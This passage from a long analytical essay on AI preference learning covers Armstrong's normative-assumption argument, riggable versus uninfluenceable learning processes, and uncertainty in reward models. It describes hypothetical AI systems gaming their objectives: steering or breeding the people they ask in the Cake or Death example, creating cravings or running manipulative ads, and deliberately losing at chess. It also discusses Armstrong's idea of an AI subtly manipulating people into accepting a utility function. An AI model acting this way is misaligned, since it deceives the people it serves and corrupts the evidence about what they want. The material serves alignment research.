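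Even if step 3 were false, step 4 would leave a problem, because a helper that assigned equal probability to the sensible reward function and its reverse would expect an average reward of zero from every option and have no reason to act. In practice, the reversal might take a few extra bits to describe. A common way of favouring simple hypotheses halves the probability for each extra bit, so three bits would make the sensible pair eight times as likely as its reverse. But if step 3 is true, the same rule makes the empty explanation far more likely than either.

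Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the empty explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard empty explanations, but others could split the complexity between the two in any proportion needed to fit the rule.

### Are the missing assumptions knowledge or choices?

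People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. A system would need some of these assumptions before it could learn the rest from data.

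Some of what is missing may be ordinary knowledge about how a person thinks. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only two particular tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. Her call fits both aims, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

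Alice's call doesn't reveal whether she wants money or wants Bob to win, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell. She wants money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and she wants Bob to win if she estimates it from his manner and calls when it is below one half. But the observer has to know that the quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning. Finding out what an internal quantity refers to is called the symbol grounding problem, and it is harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

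The observer also assumes that a preference is whatever Alice's reasoning steers towards. Armstrong thinks people choose such a definition, because nothing in the universe forces it on them. That view seems too strong for the easiest cases. A designer who built a dental assistant on the anti-rational explanation would be wrong about the man, and few people would say the designer had chosen another reasonable definition of his preferences.

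Anchoring leaves more room for choice. If someone would pay $10 for a box of chocolates after seeing a low number and $16 after seeing a high one, a complete scan of her brain might explain both prices without showing that either was her real valuation. Designers could use the lower price, the higher one or an average, and picking one would be an extrapolation choice. So the term "normative assumptions" covers some facts about people that can't be learned from behaviour, and some decisions that designers would still have to make however much they knew.

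Armstrong made a similar point about scientific concepts in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He didn't think there were many ways to repair the Newtonian concepts that relativity broke. "Temperature", by contrast, has at least two direct successors. One is the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the other is how hot or cold something feels. Before anyone distinguished the two, no measurement could have shown which one a person using the everyday word meant.

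### Predicting a person and deciding for her

A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up post about fuzziness objected that fuzziness can't replace uncertainty in a model of human behaviour. A weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function, and people often act in ways that no one should model as maximising one. Such a sum may help an AI decide what to do, but an assistance game needs a model of how people act in order to learn from them.

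The dinner guest shows the difficulty. Suppose that she picks the noisy table about half the time and the quiet one otherwise, depending on how the host phrases the question, and hardly ever picks the one in between. Extending the Bradley–Terry model to three options, with the earlier scores for each table, gives these predictions:

| Model of the guest | Noisy | Quiet | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
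| She maximises the equal mixture, with noise | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| She acts on one function or the other, depending on the phrasing | 49% | 49% | 2% |

The mixture predicts her choices badly, even if it is a fair compromise for deciding on her behalf. A model that assumes she has one exact but unknown preference predicts them no better. After she has picked each table once, that model has to treat one of the picks as a slip that had a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

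The commenter thought Armstrong needed several utility functions to describe how people behave in different contexts, and then a way to blend them into one for the AI to pursue. He asked whether the AI should also blend the utility functions of someone who acts on total utilitarianism on some days and average utilitarianism on others. In the dinner example, blending would put the guest at a table she almost never picks. That table may be a good compromise, or the fact that she rarely picks it may show that the differences between contexts matter to her, and the designers have to decide which.

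Armstrong replied that he was starting from partial models inside the person rather than from behaviour, because his result with Mindermann showed that starting from behaviour doesn't work. This explains where the utility functions would come from, but an AI still has to predict what people will do. Until it can read their minds, it will also have to infer the partial models mostly from what they say and do. The commenter was therefore right that the AI needs a separate model of behaviour. The AI's uncertainty about that model is ordinary uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce.

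### Constructing a preference by a set procedure

Armstrong set out the approach more fully in a 2019 research agenda. It begins with partial preferences, in which a person compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it. The aim is to combine these preferences into a single utility function for that person at about that time. Armstrong wanted a utility function because he thought it was more likely than other kinds of goal to stay stable if an AI modified itself.

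The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Identify the person's partial preferences, using short hypothetical questions to bring out those she isn't currently thinking about. The questions avoid long descriptions that might sway her, and answers about extreme situations get less weight.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
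3. Put them on a common scale and add them according to their weights. Preferences about what sort of person she wants to be might instead go through a smooth minimum.
4. Let her preferences about her own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. Some of these may also change how the procedure combines preferences.
5. Check the result for disasters, using judgements that don't fit easily into the earlier steps.

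The procedure removes preferences that depend on factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy, the AI should pursue her happiness and steer her away from the relationship. The procedure doesn't remove cruelty or bigotry that remains when the person knows the facts. Armstrong said that he was constructing a utility function from a small number of arbitrary choices, and he hoped that different reasonable choices would all avoid disaster. He didn't present the result as a philosophical ideal or as something already in the person that an AI could discover.

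This turns much of a fuzzy objective into an uncertain one. Once the designers have specified the procedure completely, there is an exact fact about what it would produce for a given person, even if no computer could carry it out in full. An AI can be uncertain about that result and use evidence to improve its estimate. The designers already made the choices that evidence couldn't settle when they specified the procedure. One commenter remarked that, given the procedure and the model of the person, there are no further "actual" preferences for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he spoke of synthesising preferences instead of learning them.

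The procedure was far from complete. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. A commenter replied that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong conceded that machine learning could not yet do this, and treated the difficulty as part of the symbol grounding problem. He estimated that the agenda had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

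People might also reject the result because a machine had produced it. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing it, and also considered letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting a utility function if its designers were confident that the function was fairly safe. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. An AI that can change what people say they want can also change the evidence it uses to construct their preferences.

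### When asking helps to create the answer

If Slovic is right that people often construct a preference while answering, even a sincere question can create one where none existed. Armstrong's short hypothetical questions are meant to limit this effect. The danger is greater if the AI chooses the question and is then rewarded for satisfying the preference the person states.

A toy problem called Cake or Death is an extreme case of this. An AI thinks it is equally likely that it should maximise the number of cakes or the number of deaths, and it finds causing deaths easier than baking cakes. It can ask one person which is right. The world has 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", and one called Gertrude, who would say "death". The AI will create the next generation of 1,000 people, and it can make any proportion of them Gertrudes. It may also refuse to ask anyone, or remove its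 own ability to learn.

Suppose the agent has enough resources to produce one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death counts as one point. It can score 1 if it asks Harry and 3 if it asks Gertrude. If it asks nobody, it gives each aim half the weight, and causing deaths scores 1.5. So it asks Gertrude. If its designers required it to ask someone at random, it could first create 1,000 more Gertrudes, which would raise the chance of getting her answer from 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

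The AI already knows what everyone would say, so it learns nothing about its objective by asking. Its designers have defined the objective as whatever answer it gets, so asking Gertrude makes "death" correct. This couldn't happen with ordinary evidence. A doctor choosing which test to run can't pick one that she expects, on average, to raise the probability that her patient is healthy.

An AI can also influence the person directly. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. They call this overriding a person's reward function, and recognise it when her new behaviour serves her original reward function badly. But two other explanations fit her behaviour equally well. She may still be rational but have new preferences, or the advertisements may have both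 destroyed her rationality and given her new preferences. The learner needs a normative assumption to tell these explanations apart.

A helper may have reason to manipulate people even if it thinks the desires it creates are unlikely to count as their real preferences. Suppose that it can score 10 by serving a woman's original preferences. It could instead give her a craving, then score 100 on satisfying the craving and 8 on her original preferences. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the craving would count as her real preference, its expected score from manipulating her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is higher than 10.

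### Learning processes that an AI cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions for a learning process that would prevent this. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent can only learn about those facts. In symbols,

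P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible state of affairs. The agent's actions affect what it learns about μ, but they can't change which rewards go with which μ.

A process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

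Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer of whichever parent it asks as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Whether the child can steer the process depends on what it believes about its parents:

- If the child knows that they agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
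- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child has an even chance of each answer whomever it asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", its choice of parent determines its career, so no fact about the world could have fixed the right one beforehand.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. It picks a career by picking a parent.

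An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that no reward function justifies. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because it would end up with 9 points (10 − 1), compared with 1 after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and it gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

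The researchers tested these ideas in a simulated grid where the agent can collect either money or a stethoscope, with or without visiting a parent first, and loses 0.1 reward for every step. They compared a standard agent, which learns only from answers it hears, with a *counterfactual* agent, whose objective is the answer it would have heard if it had followed a set route to the mother. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

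| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

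When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict this and avoids asking. Until it asks, it gives each career equal weight, so it scores taking the money at 4.9 points. When the mother would say "banker", the agent goes to ask her even though it could have predicted her answer, because only answers it has heard count. The counterfactual agent avoids both problems because it can use its information about the mother without visiting her.

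The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an AI to pursue whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to pursue the reward that person would have written had they never switched it on.

This keeps the AI's actions from corrupting the evidence about an uncertain objective. If the objective is fuzzy, it also supplies a new, exact answer. In the grid, the counterfactual agent does well because the researchers decided the mother's answer was right. If they had chosen the father's, a different agent would have scored better. Likewise, an AI that adopted whatever view of population ethics H endorsed after a single conversation could choose one of the 45 presentations that lead her to total utilitarianism. Its designers could prevent this by fixing all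 hundred presentations and their weights in advance. The AI would then only have to find out how H would respond, but someone would still have chosen the presentations.

The method also excludes some influence that H might welcome. If the AI tells her a fact she didn't know and she changes her mind, an objective based on what she would have said without the AI does not reflect the change. Designers could instead specify what she would say after hearing certain facts from a neutral source, but they would have to choose the facts and the source.

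Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of an uninfluenceable process must rigorously work out many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to be able to correct their choices later therefore have to give the AI some opportunity to influence the corrections.

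## How confident a learned model of preferences can be

An AI that can't influence its own evidence still has to work out how much confidence the evidence supports. With preferences, even the meaning of "60 per cent confident" can be unclear. It could mean that there is a right answer, which the AI expects to find six times in ten, that six people in ten agree with the AI's answer, or that one person agrees with it on six occasions out of ten. The models that developers usually train on human comparisons produce a single number that could mean any of these.

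### Ten judgements and a thousand

Most reward models for language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which applies a logistic function to the difference between two responses' scores to get the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If people prefer response A to response B in 60 per cent of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The gap is the same whether A won 6 comparisons out of 10 or 600 out of 1,000, although the larger sample is much better evidence. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts from a uniform prior, which treats every win rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 6 wins in 10, it estimates the rate at 0.58, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the chance that B would win more often in the long run is still 27 per cent. After 600 wins in 1,000, the estimate is 0.60, the standard deviation is about 0.015, and the chance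 that B would win more often is below one in a billion.

The additional 990 comparisons hardly help the learner predict the next one. Even if the learner knew that the rate was exactly 0.6, a single judgement would be nearly as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 0.97 bits compared with the coin's 1 bit.

Researchers call the part of a prediction's uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and the part that would remain aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models from ETH Zurich, gives the two usual ways of dividing the total. Let Y be the next judgement and θ whatever the model doesn't know, which here is the win rate:

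Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + E_θ(H[Y | θ])

Var is variance, E is an average, H is entropy, and I is the information that Y and θ carry about each other. In both equations the first term on the right is epistemic, and it is large when plausible values of θ lead to different predictions. The second is the average unpredictability that would remain if someone revealed θ. For the two samples, the entropy version gives these figures in bits:

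| Evidence | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.721 |
| 6 wins in 10 | 0.980 | 0.058 | 0.922 |
| 600 wins in 1,000 | 0.971 | 0.001 | 0.970 |

Epistemic uncertainty almost disappears. Aleatoric uncertainty grows, because the data rule out rates near 0 and 1, where judgements would be easy to predict. The learner becomes very sure that the judgements are split nearly evenly.

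### What a 60–40 split can mean

At least three populations would produce this split:

- Everyone slightly prefers A, but people judge carelessly and pick B 40 per cent of the time.
- Sixty per cent of people firmly prefer A, and the other 40 per cent firmly prefer B.
- Nobody has a settled view. Each person's answer depends on the wording of the question, and 60 per cent of the wordings favour A.

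A reward gap of 0.41 fits all three populations equally well, but a developer should treat them differently. If everyone slightly prefers A, the chatbot should always give A. If users split into two groups with firm preferences, it should try to find out which group a user belongs to. If nobody has a settled view, learning more about a user will not reveal an exact preference, and someone has to decide how to treat the different wordings.

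Only people with no settled view have fuzzy preferences. Carelessness and disagreement also produce aleatoric uncertainty, so a high level of it doesn't show that anyone's preferences are fuzzy. If two groups hold firm, opposing views, each person's objective is exact, but the population's objective may still be fuzzy because someone has to choose how to combine the two groups' preferences.

More anonymous comparisons wouldn't distinguish the three populations, but asking people again would. The table gives the chance that two answers match:

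| Population | Same person, same wording | Same person, new wording | Different people, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless judges who agree | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Two firm groups | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| No settled view | 100% | 52% | 52% |

The 52 per cent is the chance of drawing A twice or B twice, 0.6² + 0.4². To use the other two columns, a developer has to record who gave each answer and ask that person the same question more than once. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. Real populations will mix all three cases, so the developer would have to estimate how much of the disagreement each one explains.

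A "no preference" answer also helps, though the experiments on individual choice showed that not everyone who gives it has a fuzzy preference. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of image labelling, annotators could similarly answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each possible digit. The researchers converted each person's answers into probabilities for the labels, and used the share of "Unsure" answers as a separate uncertainty score for each person and image.

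Preference data for language models seldom preserve how strongly annotators preferred a response. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which forced annotators to lean one way. Whatever the scale, almost everyone then converts the answers into a chosen and a rejected response for Bradley–Terry training, so a strong preference and a reluctant guess become the same data point.

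### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual judgements behind two data sets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

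The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements by hand. A disagreement could have several causes. The most common was response length, a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth of cases the prompt was ambiguous. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response introduced itself as a database, and the other only displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, were a factor in 14 and 24 per cent of cases respectively.

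None of these causes requires a fuzzy preference. The user who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt presumably knew what they wanted, and an assistant could have asked. A response either contains an error or doesn't, and a person's taste in length may be stable. Much of the uncertainty that looks irreducible in these data sets would therefore shrink if the model had information about who was asking and what they meant. But different people judged each pair, and no one was asked the same question twice, so the data can't show how many annotators would have changed their minds.

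Reward models trained in the standard way capture these disagreements poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores to predict how helpful people would find a response on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training on each annotator's own scores narrowed these gaps, but the model still didn't distinguish disputed pairs well from agreed ones.

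### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The annotator's utility is u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, but the reward model has to give each response a single score that doesn't depend on z.

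Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B includes it, and that users value the responses as follows:

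| Users | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Poorer | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B, although B is far better on average. If the poorer students valued B at only 0.1, its average would fall to 0.04 and A would be better, but every user would still make the same choices. Comparisons show which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, any fixed method of turning comparisons into scores will produce a different ranking from average utility for some population.

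If people could report their utilities on a common scale, fitting a model to those numbers by least squares would recover the average. But the developer would first have to justify the scale, which is the problem of normalisation again. The researchers also warn that catering to whichever users have the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Bradley–Terry model instead learns to rank responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score. Under these conditions, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate match its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

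The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two responses, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose a third response, C, mentions the grant only in passing, and the richer users rank the responses A, B, C while the poorer users rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
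| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 ahead of A, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of users prefer B to A. The true figure is 40 per cent. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this error. If the poorer students value B at 10, B is also better on average, but the model would give B the highest score even if they valued it at 0.1.

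If the richer users all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's caution about the comparison with voting. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, and the data change as the model does. Developers therefore also influence the ranking by choosing which responses to compare.

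### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single value. One version outputs a mean and a variance. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. Both estimate variation caused by hidden context, so the range needn't shrink to a single value as data accumulate.

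The first test of the method used an artificial problem in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. The utility of an option below 0.8 was the number itself. The utility of an option at or above 0.8 was either zero or twice the number, depending on a hidden coin toss. An ordinary model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utility. The distributional models gave wide ranges of scores to the options above 0.8, where the coin toss affected utility.

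The researchers then used real comparisons of chatbot responses collected by Anthropic. For half of the data, annotators had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The combined data had no labels showing which instruction applied. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the response explains. In the version with a mean and a variance, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

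So the method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. But the absolute figures are hard to interpret, because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other. A developer would need a comparable data set without the conflict to know what counts as low. A low r² also doesn't identify the source, since careless judging would lower it too.

The team also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each test paired a harmful response with a safe one. A cautious version of each distributional model scored a response by the bottom 1 per cent of the range of scores the model estimated for it.

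| Model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

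Estimating a range made the models safer only after the researchers added a rule for using it. Without the rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The rule is a further design choice that lets a strong objection under one instruction outweigh approval under the other. This is useful against jailbreaks but might make a chatbot too timid when people merely disagree about style.

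### Newer ways to represent disagreement

A mean and a variance look like the natural way to keep quality apart from disagreement, but comparisons alone don't determine them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why. In their model, each response's utility follows a normal distribution, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

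Here r is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60 per cent win rate requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25. The gap between the means could be 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number does not change the predictions.

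They propose asking two further questions about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a utility of at least 0 and "good" means at least 2. If 84 per cent of judgements call a response acceptable and 16 per cent call it good, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. The two thresholds fix the scale, so someone still has to choose their values.

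Fang and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model on HelpSteer3, another data set with several annotators per pair. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the plain Bradley–Terry model picked the better response 79.4 per cent of the time. A mean-and-variance model without the extra questions scored 78.7 per cent, and versions with those questions scored between 79.9 and 83.8. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy rose from 60.9 per cent to between 61.4 and 63.0. Other AI models had answered the extra questions, so part of the gain may come from their additional judgements.

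*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a set of weighted ones. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the Pell Grant example, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce all the win rates, including the one the Bradley–Terry model got wrong. The researchers prove that a small set can come close to this standard for any population, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard. In their experiments, the sets matched annotators' splits better than the best possible single ranking. A developer could use such a set to show people a range of answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or sample from the viewpoints in proportion to their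 weights.

The functions in the set need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if annotators were spread equally over all six possible rankings, although a third of annotators would then rank B last and nobody does in the first population. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't recover the true mixture and aim only to match the splits. They also assume that each annotator has a complete ranking, so their method would represent people with no settled view as members of factions.

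A simpler approach is to train a model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this proportion is the correct target and that a majority label distorts it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers of hateful and offensive posts. On posts that annotators disputed, training on proportions brought no significant improvement over majority labels, and a third classifier, which predicted each annotator's label separately and averaged the results, scored lowest. But both were less confident than the majority-label classifier when they confused hateful posts with offensive ones. Average confidence in these mistakes was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with proportions and 0.50 with separate annotators.

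Two other methods deal with an individual's own doubts. *FGD-Align*, a 2026 conference paper by Pan, Yu and colleagues, converts each answer into a range called a fuzzy number. "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8, centred on 0.7, and a tie becomes 0.4 to 0.6. The paper reports better accuracy than several standard methods and more robustness to ambiguity. But every answer gets a range of the same width, and the method eventually reduces the combined range to its centre, so the ranges don't show how undecided a particular person was.

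Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, ask people how confident they are in their preferences. A person compares two robot movements and chooses one of four levels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain". The robot first learns how each user applies these labels, then gives less weight to less confident choices. In three simulated tasks, the method predicted preferences significantly more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

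Peng and colleagues treat hesitation as a sign that the two options are nearly indistinguishable, but their own example suggests another reason for it. Alice has to choose whether a robot carries coffee over her keyboard or over her headphones, and she hesitates because both are valuable to her. The two routes aren't alike, and she would prefer a third. In Flanigan and Si's terms, she is conflicted rather than indifferent, and a confidence rating alone can't distinguish conflict from indifference.

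### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Researchers often test whether a model separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by creating each kind artificially. For aleatoric uncertainty, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training data. For epistemic uncertainty, it gave the model inputs unlike those in training. The model's uncertainty rose in both cases. But swapped labels imitate careless annotators, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle firm disagreement or fuzzy preferences.

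The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate when the disagreement comes from real annotators. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a model to recognise facial expressions and produce a separate score for each kind. The aleatoric score correlated with annotators' disagreement at 0.657, as intended, but the epistemic score also correlated with it, at 0.586. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation for the aleatoric score was 0.785 when the model had trained on records of disagreement and 0.523 when it hadn't. A developer who discards individual judgements therefore loses much of the information needed to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

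What counts as aleatoric also depends on the model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that adding a feature can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Suppose the developer who saw 6 wins in 10 learns that all six votes for A came from richer users and all four votes for B from poorer ones. Adding income to the model explains most of what looked like irreducible randomness. But the model now has to estimate a separate rate for each group, from six judgements and four, so the share of each prediction's variance that comes from lack of data rises from 8 per cent to 11 per cent for richer users and 14 per cent for poorer ones.

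*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account contains contradictions and should be replaced. One problem is that researchers use "aleatoric" both for uncertainty that a given class of models can't reduce and for randomness inherent in the data source. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports proposals to place sources of uncertainty on a spectrum, and notes that estimates of epistemic uncertainty may themselves be uncertain.

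"Epistemic" can also be too narrow. Machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean uncertainty about a trained model's parameters, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares their vocabulary with that of physicists. In the Pell Grant example, enough data would remove that uncertainty and still leave the model predicting that 58 per cent of users prefer B. The error comes from assuming that one score per response can explain everyone's choices, and the usual calculation relies on the same assumption. This is a failure of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

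Fuzziness doesn't fit neatly into either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Armstrong's H endorsed different views of population ethics depending on how someone introduced the subject. An AI that knows how she would respond to each of the hundred presentations, but not which one she will hear, has considerable aleatoric uncertainty about her answer. If it also learns which one she will hear, it can predict her answer exactly. Both kinds of uncertainty are then zero, but her objective is still just as fuzzy, because knowing how she would answer each version of a question doesn't determine which version should count.

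### Reporting confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches observed frequency. When it gives A a 60 per cent chance against B, A should win about 60 per cent of such comparisons. To measure this, *RewardUQ* sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual win rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In two models that *RewardUQ* examined closely, this average gap was below 0.1 for every method compared. No method was consistently both the most accurate and the best calibrated. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be more overconfident.

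A model can be well calibrated without learning anything. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so a model that always answers 50 per cent will be perfectly calibrated but useless, which is why *RewardUQ* also measures accuracy. Calibration also can't show why judgments are split. A prediction of 60 per cent is equally well calibrated whether the judges were careless, formed two groups with firm opposing preferences, or had no settled view.

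For disputed pairs, Pan and colleagues propose a score that rewards predictions close to 50 per cent. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split scores 0.9, while one that wrongly predicts an even split for the same pair scores 1. If the aim is to describe what people think, the target should be the actual split.

A more basic problem with a fuzzy objective is that there may be no outcome to check a percentage against. We can use the simulations to confirm a 45 per cent chance that H will endorse total utilitarianism after one of the hundred presentations, but no observation could confirm or correct a 45 per cent chance that total utilitarianism is her real view. A report should therefore specify whose judgement is being predicted and under what conditions.

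A developer should report the uncertainty about that percentage separately. If A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the developer could report that 60 per cent of judgements favour A, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 57 and 63 per cent. If A wins 6 of 10, the range would be about 31 to 83 per cent. If the data include repeated questions, the developer should also report the share of people who reversed their answer and the share who said they had no preference. Without such data, the developer should not claim to know why the judgements are split.

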